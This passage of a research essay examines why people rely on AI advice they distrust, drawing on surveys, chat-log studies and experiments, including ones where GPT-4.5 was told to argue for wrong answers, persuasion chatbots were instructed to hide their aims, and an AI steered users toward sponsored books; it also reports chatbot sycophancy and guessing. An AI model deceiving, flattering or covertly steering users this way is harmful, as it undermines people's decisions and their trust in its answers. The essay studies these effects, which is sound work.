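Pal and colleagues argue that trust depends on how competent a source seems, while reliance depends on access and anonymity. But the example shows that trust can still affect reliance even when the two differ. A person's trust affects how likely she thinks the advice is to be right, and she weighs that against how difficult or embarrassing the advice is to get. In the first version of the example, she would switch to the doctor if she thought the AI was right less than 65% of the time.

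Trust in the alternatives matters as well. In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025), 55 Colombian students chose an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest as their guide in each of 30 situations. On average, they had rated their trust in AI at 3.2, below peers (3.6) and adults (3.7). Yet they chose AI 28% of the time, more often than any other guide except adults (35%).

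The kind of question explains much of this. The students mostly preferred AI for facts, such as the year the light bulb was invented, and people for social and moral questions. Students who trusted peers, adults and priests less were more likely to choose AI, which Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas call "deferred trust". This fits the idea that people turn to AI when they have little trust in the alternatives, but 55 students is a very small sample for the machine-learning models behind the finding. The situations were also imaginary, so nobody had to act on the advice.

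### Planning to check

Someone who distrusts a chatbot may ask it anyway because she intends to check what it tells her. In the example, this can make the AI worth using even when wrong advice costs 300. Suppose that checking takes 4 points of effort and catches half of the AI's mistakes, and that she ignores any advice she finds to be wrong:

value of asking the AI and checking = 0.70 × 100 − 0.15 × 300 − 4 = 21

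This is slightly better than seeing the doctor (20) and far better than using the AI without checking (−20). Her distrust is useful here because it makes her check.

Conversation logs show that people do question AI answers, but much more often in some conversations than in others. In the logs that Biswas and Lin studied, the overall rate of questioning was 28.7%. Among conversations with at least five replies to a checkable claim or recommendation, the most sceptical tenth had a rate of about 71% or more. These very sceptical conversations made up 14% of those that began with a request for technical help and 12% of those that began with a search for information, but only 5% of those that began with a writing task.

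Users were more likely to question or dispute an AI's answer if they had doubted the previous one. The chance was 18% after they had gone along with an answer, 39% after they had asked for support for it, and 45% after they had disputed it. But Biswas and Lin found that most of this repetition comes from differences between conversations. Some contain a lot of doubt throughout, perhaps because the user is warier or the AI is doing badly.

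Much of the questioning in these logs is also a weak form of checking, because a user who types "Are you sure?" is asking the same system that made the claim. Users rarely had better evidence in the conversation. About 32% of the answers seemed to invoke research, experts, reports or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a web address. The 32% is probably too high, because a small check suggested that about a third of the phrases the software flagged didn't refer to an authority. The 1.3% may be too low, if the records lack some links that users saw.

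The logs don't show checks made elsewhere, but in Yun and Bickmore's small survey, only about a fifth of those who had used a chatbot for health information said they had checked it against another source. About a third of people who use AI for health distrust its answers, so many distrustful users probably don't check, though the two figures come from different surveys. Planning to check is a good reason to consult an AI one distrusts, but it seems to explain only some of this use.

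### Fluent and agreeable answers

A person may begin a conversation with an AI doubting its advice and lose those doubts along the way. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas cite earlier research suggesting that fluent, authoritative answers make people less vigilant. A pollster who asks about AI in general days later would record the person's doubts but miss that they had faded during the conversation.

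In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied how often people ask a chatbot to judge or decide a personal matter for them. For example, someone might ask "Am I being unreasonable for setting this boundary?" instead of asking how different people might see the boundary so that she can decide for herself. The researchers analysed 95,000 messages that 1,015 people had sent to chatbots in a longer study of sycophancy, and found that chatbots biased towards a particular point of view led people to ask for more verdicts and decisions.

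In a separate experiment with 520 people, those who saw AI as warmer and more positive also used it more in this way. They may not have thought it accurate, since someone can find a chatbot patient and kind and still tell a pollster that it makes things up. The British trial's tentative finding about flattery is consistent with this.

Logs give less support to the idea that people simply fall for an authoritative tone. If they did, they should question confident answers less. Biswas and Lin found no clear sign that users asked for support less often after confident wording, and users disputed such answers slightly more often. Users were also slightly more likely to question answers that invoked an outside authority. When the AI expressed uncertainty, the odds that a user asked for support instead of going along with the answer were only about 10% higher.

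These comparisons control for topic and answer length, but they cannot show what caused the replies. Confident answers may contain more claims that are easy to dispute. The software also searched only for certain phrases, and persuasive writing involves more than sounding certain. Still, the evidence that an agreeable chatbot draws people in is somewhat stronger than the evidence that a confident one stops them from asking questions.

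### What people don't admit or don't notice

Some of the gap may come from social desirability bias, the tendency to give survey answers that make one look good. People might exaggerate their distrust of AI because caution sounds responsible, which would make the gap look larger than it is. If they instead play down how much they use AI because they are ashamed, the true gap is larger than surveys suggest.

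Most of the evidence on AI concerns people hiding their use of it. The University of Chicago describes a study by Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas in which about 60% of the undergraduates surveyed said they used AI, but the group estimated that about 90% of their peers did. When asked to explain the difference, undergraduates mostly mentioned shame and the fear of seeming unable to do the work.

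According to The Hechinger Report, which covers education, the first survey had 338 respondents and the second had 98. It adds that students may overestimate how many of their peers use AI because they see ChatGPT open on other people's laptops. Students often overestimate how much their peers drink for similar reasons.

The two accounts also describe the 90% differently. In The Hechinger Report's version, 90% of students believed that "the average student" uses AI. If that was the question, there may be nothing to explain. If 60% of students use AI, the average student does use it, and everyone could truthfully say so.

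People who are ashamed of using AI for coursework may not be ashamed of asking it about a blood test, and in some settings people have a reason to exaggerate their use. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the interviewer suggested that employees might overstate their use because their employers want them to use AI, and Imas agreed that context matters. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) points out that respondents may overstate their use of AI for emotional support because it seems normal, or understate it because of stigma.

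Pollsters can't easily remove social desirability bias. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) reviews the usual remedies and finds that some can fail because they confuse respondents or make a question seem more sensitive.

People may also misreport their use because they haven't noticed it. In another part of their research, Cheng and colleagues asked 52 Americans how they used chatbots, then had them upload their chat histories, about 141,000 messages in total. The participants ranked getting a decision from the AI fourth among their uses, but it was the most common in their records. They ranked hearing different perspectives second, but it was second to last in the records. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent use.

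These people had little reason to lie, since they knew they would upload their records. Two thirds expressed surprise at the results, including one who wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" Almost half said they used AI more than they would like.

The study is a limited guide to reliance. The researchers chose people who already used chatbots for personal questions, and only 52 of the 139 who qualified for the upload completed it. A language model sorted the messages and would count "Make a plan for what I should do this evening" as asking the AI to decide. A chat history also doesn't show whether anyone carried out the plan.

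People can also be wrong about their reasons. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants named urgency as their main reason for wanting AI's help with emails, but urgency did not predict when they wanted it. The researchers suggest that participants named it because stressful, urgent emails are easy to remember and a deadline is a respectable excuse. Speed is also the most common reason people give for asking AI about their health. Speed probably does matter to many of them, but surveys may overstate its importance relative to reasons that are harder to admit, such as embarrassment.

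### Is it a mistake to rely on AI?

Whether someone should use advice she distrusts depends on how often it is right. The 70% in the example was invented, and the best recent results are higher. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in the journal *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, order tests and debate the results. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for general physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

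The Korean news site iNews24 (2026) reports that the physicians got only 22% of the hard cases right without reference materials. It also relays TechCrunch's objection that real hospitals would give such cases to specialists or teams, not generalists. The comparison therefore makes doctors look worse than the ones a patient with a rare disease would see. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the cases were simulated and the study did not establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft has planned a hospital study.

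If the AI in the example were right 83% of the time, asking it would be worth 32 points even if wrong advice lost 300 points, compared with 20 for asking the doctor. But the woman with the blood test is using a chatbot, not MAI-DxO. In the simulation, MAI-DxO could get any finding or test result it needed. Her chatbot can't order another test, and she may forget to mention a symptom.

Another weakness of ordinary chatbots is that they often guess when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports the testing firm's results from November 2026. When they didn't know the answer to a factual question, OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, guessed 59% of the time and its cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol guessed 55% of the time, both at their highest effort setting. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported a fall from 92% for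 GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's models therefore guess much less than they did, but the newest flagship guesses slightly more than the one before it.

A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the answers are wrong, because it leaves out the questions that the model gets right. If a is the share of questions it answers correctly and h is the share of the others on which it guesses, then:

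share of its answers that are right = a / (a + h × (1 − a))

With h = 0.59, a model that gets 90% of questions right would be right in about 94% of the answers it gives. On harder questions, where it gets only 60% right, about 72% of the answers it gives would be right, close to the 70% in the example. The 90% and 60% are illustrative values of a, but they show why a question's subject matters so much.

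On these figures, consulting a chatbot that one distrusts is usually sensible. Acting on its answer without checking is also sensible if a mistake would do little harm or no better advice is available. It is unwise if a mistake would do serious harm, the question is hard and a doctor or lawyer is available. The distrust is also reasonable, because a chatbot may sound equally sure when it is right and when it is guessing. A current chatbot will probably explain correctly what a high potassium level means, since that is a common question, but it is more likely to guess about how two rare drugs interact.

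## Do people stop following an AI after learning it is unreliable?

People usually rely on an AI less once they have seen proof of its mistakes, though some still follow its advice. Without that proof, they may follow an assistant just as often when it is always wrong as when it is always right. Warnings can lower trust in a chatbot without helping people decide when to use it.

### Four experiments with a misleading assistant

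The most direct test comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, by Cameron Jones and colleagues. In each of four experiments, participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five with an adviser and answered those again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct.

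In the first four conversations, which established the assistant's track record, it argued for the right answer every time with some participants, half the time with others, and never with the rest. In the fifth, it argued against every participant's own answer, and the researchers counted how many people changed their answer.

In Experiment 1, 123 psychology students saw the correct answer after every conversation. On the final question, 95% switched if the assistant had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. The last group had only about 36 people, so the true figure for it could plausibly be between 45% and 77%.

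Some of them might have switched without the assistant's influence, because the final question was one they felt unsure about. The researchers estimated how often this would happen:

chance of switching anyway = (1 − confidence in first answer) / 2

The rate of switching by chance would range from zero for participants who were certain to 50% for those with no confidence. Average confidence was 21%, so about 40% would have switched anyway. Even an assistant that had already made four mistakes raised that rate by about 21 points.

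These participants rated the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 when asked how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation. But they gave this rating after seeing whether the assistant was right about the final question. Some may have distrusted it less when they switched, so the result doesn't prove that 61% followed an assistant they already rated so poorly.

The students also had little reason to trust themselves. They had answered only 49% of the 30 questions correctly, about what guessing would produce, and the feedback had just shown them that two of their own four answers were wrong. Someone who doubts both herself and the assistant may choose the answer with the better argument. But each question had only two possible answers, so a student who expected the assistant to keep being wrong should have rejected its answer every time.

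Experiment 2 repeated the test with 128 students who received no feedback. The assistant's record then made no difference, as 90% switched if it had always been right and 89% if it had always been wrong. All the students had read an instruction to think critically because the assistant might not always be correct.

In Experiment 3, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. This time, the final question was one the student had answered correctly and with great confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always supported the wrong answer. Half the students discussed the question with the assistant, while the other half saw only a one-line hint naming its answer. The table shows how many switched to the wrong answer.

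| Assistant's record | Feedback | After a conversation | After a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | Yes | 67% | 25% |
| Always wrong | Yes | 21% | 6% |
| Always right | No | 38% | 19% |
| Always wrong | No | 48% | 16% |

Without feedback, the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. With feedback, most students resisted the assistant that had always been wrong. But switching on this question always meant giving up a right answer for a wrong one, so feedback also increased overreliance among students whose assistant had always been right, from 38% to 67%. A good record is a sensible reason to trust an adviser, but it also makes an occasional false answer more convincing.

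Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and "is lost rather than gained". The rise from 38% to 67% doesn't fit this well, because people seem to have relied more on an assistant after seeing that it had been right.

### Do people treat human advisers differently?

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The researchers recruited 386 American adults online, some of whom acted as advisers, and gave every decision-maker feedback. The advisers had been right either every time or half the time. Nobody told the decision-makers whether they were talking to a person or an AI, but 94% of those talking to the AI guessed correctly.

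Across all the conversations, people ended up choosing the AI's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time. On the final question, the AI persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Mistakes therefore reduced the AI's influence much more than the human advisers', but an AI that had been wrong half the time was still about as persuasive as a person who had always been right.

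This doesn't show that people forgive humans more easily. The human advisers were ordinary participants who had to argue against their own first answer in 48% of their conversations. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when arguing for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One wrote that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. An adviser who gives the right answer for a reason like that may get little credit for it. A doctor with a good record would presumably gain more trust.

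### Why useful feedback is rare

People taking a quiz can find out immediately whether an answer was right. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know, and that the results of financial, dietary or career advice may take a long time to appear. Other causes also affect those results. If a chatbot tells a woman that a high value on her blood test is harmless, and she feels well for the next year, she still can't tell whether the chatbot was right or she was lucky.

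A simple example shows how much less she learns from results like these. Suppose she wants to know whether her chatbot is a good one, which is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, which is right 50% of the time. If a quiz marks its answers, a mistake is five times as likely to come from the poor chatbot:

strength of evidence from a wrong quiz answer = 0.50 / 0.10 = 5

Now suppose she asks about minor illnesses, and people recover within a week in 90% of cases after right advice and 80% after wrong advice. She sees only whether she recovers. The chance that she doesn't is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.11 with the good chatbot and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15 with the poor one:

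strength of evidence from a failure to recover = 0.15 / 0.11 ≈ 1.4

She would need about five such failures in a row to learn as much as she would from one wrong quiz answer. She would usually recover with either chatbot, and might credit the chatbot for her recovery.

Legal and personal advice can be even harder to judge. A tenant who settles with his landlord never finds out whether a court would have accepted the chatbot's argument, and someone who leaves a partner can't know how staying would have turned out. A professional can supply some of the missing feedback, but many people who ask AI about their health don't follow up with one.

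People may also notice an assistant's mistakes and still follow its advice when they are unsure. In Experiment 2, students who received no feedback still judged that the always-right assistant had made fewer mistakes than the always-wrong one. In the first four conversations, where they were confident of their answers, they resisted false claims more than true ones. But on the final question, where they were unsure, they followed both assistants equally. Similarly, a nurse might catch a chatbot's mistake about nursing and still believe its advice about her pension.

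The evidence on feedback comes mainly from students at one American university, whose average age was about 21. Experiment 4 had older participants, but it didn't include an always-wrong assistant or a group without feedback. No participants were paid for right answers, and in Experiment 1 the average conversation lasted little more than a minute. Someone asking a chatbot about a lump in her neck would probably think harder about its answer than a student asking about a physics puzzle, though she might also be more eager to believe it.

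### Distrust and compliance after a disclosure

A person can also follow advice they distrust because refusing it feels awkward. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) paired strangers as advisers and choosers. The chooser picked one of two lotteries, A or B, and could see that A had better prizes. Most advisers got a reward only if the chooser took B. Some had to disclose this, and others had to keep it quiet.

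In the first experiment, 42% of choosers took the worse lottery when the adviser did not disclose the reward, and 76% took it when the adviser did. Among choosers whose adviser recommended the worse lottery, disclosure lowered trust in the advice from 3.35 to 2.86 on a five-point scale. It also made them feel more pressured to help the adviser and more uncomfortable about refusing. When the researchers raised the top prize to a $50 voucher, disclosure increased the share who took the worse lottery from 30% to 75%.

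Much of this effect came from having to face the adviser. In another experiment, 77% chose B when the adviser disclosed the reward in person, but only 43% did when the researchers disclosed it and said that the adviser didn't know. People trusted the advice about equally in both cases. A further experiment let people change their minds after the adviser left. Of those who had heard a disclosure and a recommendation to take B, 88% chose it in front of the adviser, but only 50% kept that choice.

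Some of the effect of disclosure remained when people chose in private. Among people who made their only choice after the adviser had left, 59% followed a recommendation to take B if they had heard a disclosure, compared with 15% if they had not. The adviser would still gain or lose a voucher depending on what they chose.

Later research suggests other reasons why disclosure can backfire. In *Insinuation Anxiety*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018) found that people worry that rejecting the advice will look like distrust. In *The paradox of disclosure*, Sah (2023) writes that disclosing an interest can raise trust because it makes the adviser seem more expert.

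These pressures should be weaker with a chatbot, since a user can close the window without disappointing anyone. That would fit Greubel and colleagues' fund experiment, in which disclosing the bank's financial interest hardly changed the chatbot's influence.

### Moral advice from an AI with a bad source

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022), in *Zombies in the Loop?*, gave people a reason to distrust an AI before it advised them. Participants imagined choosing between a friend and a stranger, for example when hiring for a job that suited the stranger better. An adviser told them that favouring the friend was either acceptable or unacceptable. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they would favour the stranger. The table shows how much the average rating differed between the two kinds of advice.

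| Description of the adviser | Effect of the advice |
|---|---|
| Impartial person | 16.0 points |
| AI imitating impartial people | 12.8 points |
| AI whose advice has an unknown basis | 11.0 points |
| Convicted criminal | 1.6 points |
| AI imitating convicted criminals | 17.5 points |

Participants practically ignored the criminal's advice, but they followed the AI that imitated criminals about as much as they followed an impartial person. Krügel and colleagues call this overtrust, although they didn't ask participants how much they trusted the adviser. Some participants may not have seen the criminals' judgements as a reason for distrust once an AI had processed them.

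The comparison between the criminal and the AI is also weakened because the researchers ran the AI version before the human version instead of randomly assigning people to one or the other. About 40% of participants in the AI version were men, compared with 63% in the human version. Adjusting for this and other differences changed the result only slightly.

About three quarters of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. Most of them could have been right, although Krügel and colleagues see a risk of self-deception. When the AI that imitated criminals approved of favouring the friend, 36% of participants leaned towards the friend, compared with 15% when it disapproved. The advice could have produced that difference by changing only about one decision in five.

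People can't check advice on a moral dilemma against a correct answer, so they can't easily find out that it was bad. They may not need much of an argument to follow it, either. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that the advice influenced people's judgments even when it came without reasons. In the quiz experiments, by contrast, a conversation persuaded far more people than a bare hint did.

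### Warnings and disclaimers

Telling people that they are talking to an AI makes little difference to how much it persuades them if they already know. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. The chatbot moved their opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. At least 98% of people in every group realised that they were talking to an AI.

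A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. This cut the change in opinion to 6.3 points, which still left half of the chatbot's influence. These participants also found the chatbot colder and more manipulative than those who saw only the label did. Their remaining change in opinion may have been reasonable, because a biased source can still make a good argument and this chatbot had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence.

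Disclosing a chatbot's incentives and tactics reduced its influence in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), an experiment in which a chatbot tried to steer 488 people towards a hidden objective. Users who saw the disclosures during the conversation shifted their beliefs 78% less towards that objective than users who didn't, and they revised their views of the chatbot's intentions and reliability. Even so, some didn't actively resist or end the conversation after learning what it was doing.

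A general warning about risks may lower trust without helping people decide what to do. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested warnings about AI in an experiment with 500 people. The warnings reduced trust, especially when they concerned health, but didn't make people more confident about deciding when to rely on AI. People who knew less about AI tended to lose more trust, again without gaining confidence. For some health tasks, the warnings also changed whether people preferred a chatbot or an ordinary search. But confidence is a poor measure of good judgement, since someone who has just learned about a risk may be right to feel less sure.

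According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), two experiments on warnings measured reliance but not scepticism. In one, medical students saw either ChatGPT's standard warning that it can make mistakes or no warning. The other tested a disclaimer on problems from a law school entrance exam. If a warning doesn't change reliance in such an experiment, researchers can't tell whether people ignored it or became more sceptical and followed the AI anyway.

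People can also recognise a fault in a chatbot without trusting it less than a person. In the charity experiment, Maier and colleagues found that participants rated the chatbot as both more sycophantic and more trustworthy than the human advisers. Biswas and Lin cite research suggesting that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can also raise trust even when they barely support the answer.

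People may stick with a choice even after learning that an AI influenced it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), an AI steered people towards sponsored books. Without a warning, fewer than one in four noticed the steering, and an explicit warning with "Sponsored" labels raised detection only modestly. After the researchers revealed the steering, the large majority of those who had decided to keep their book still kept it. They may have wanted the book anyway, so this is weak evidence that they still trusted the AI.

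News about AI failures can also act as a warning. AI use rose in the American polls of 2025 and 2026, so any failures reported in those years didn't cause a lasting fall in the total number of users. But some people could have stopped using AI after a particular story while others started. To measure the effect of a reported failure, researchers would need to follow the same users before and after it and ask which had heard about it. A news story is also weaker feedback than a marked quiz, because a user can't tell from a chatbot's mistake in someone else's court case whether her own answer was wrong.

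### An AI that works against its user

An unreliable AI that makes honest mistakes is less dangerous than one that works against its user. People can benefit from the unreliable AI if they check its answers, because it will often be right. A hostile AI can choose which falsehoods to tell and defend them when challenged.

The always-wrong assistant in the quiz experiments was hostile in this sense, but participants couldn't tell. In Experiment 1, they rated it about as likely that its false statements were mistakes (5.7 out of 7) as that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9). The researchers told them the truth only at the end. The results therefore show that people follow an AI that is secretly working against them, not that they follow one they know to be hostile.

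The disclosure experiments come closer, because some participants knew the chatbot was trying to influence them. But the political chatbot's users had nothing to lose by changing their opinion. They also had to exchange at least two rounds of messages with it, so the experiment couldn't measure how many would have refused to talk to it. In the lottery experiments, people gave up better prizes despite knowing about the adviser's interest, but the adviser was a person, often standing in front of them.

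In a better test, researchers would tell people that an AI gains when they lose, let them decide whether to consult it, and pay them according to the result. Some might still consult it because they think they can spot the bad advice or have nobody else to ask. Researchers could offer more than a gift voucher, but they couldn't ethically test whether real patients follow a hostile chatbot's advice. Sah and colleagues raised a similar concern about pressing people to follow bad advice when the stakes are high.
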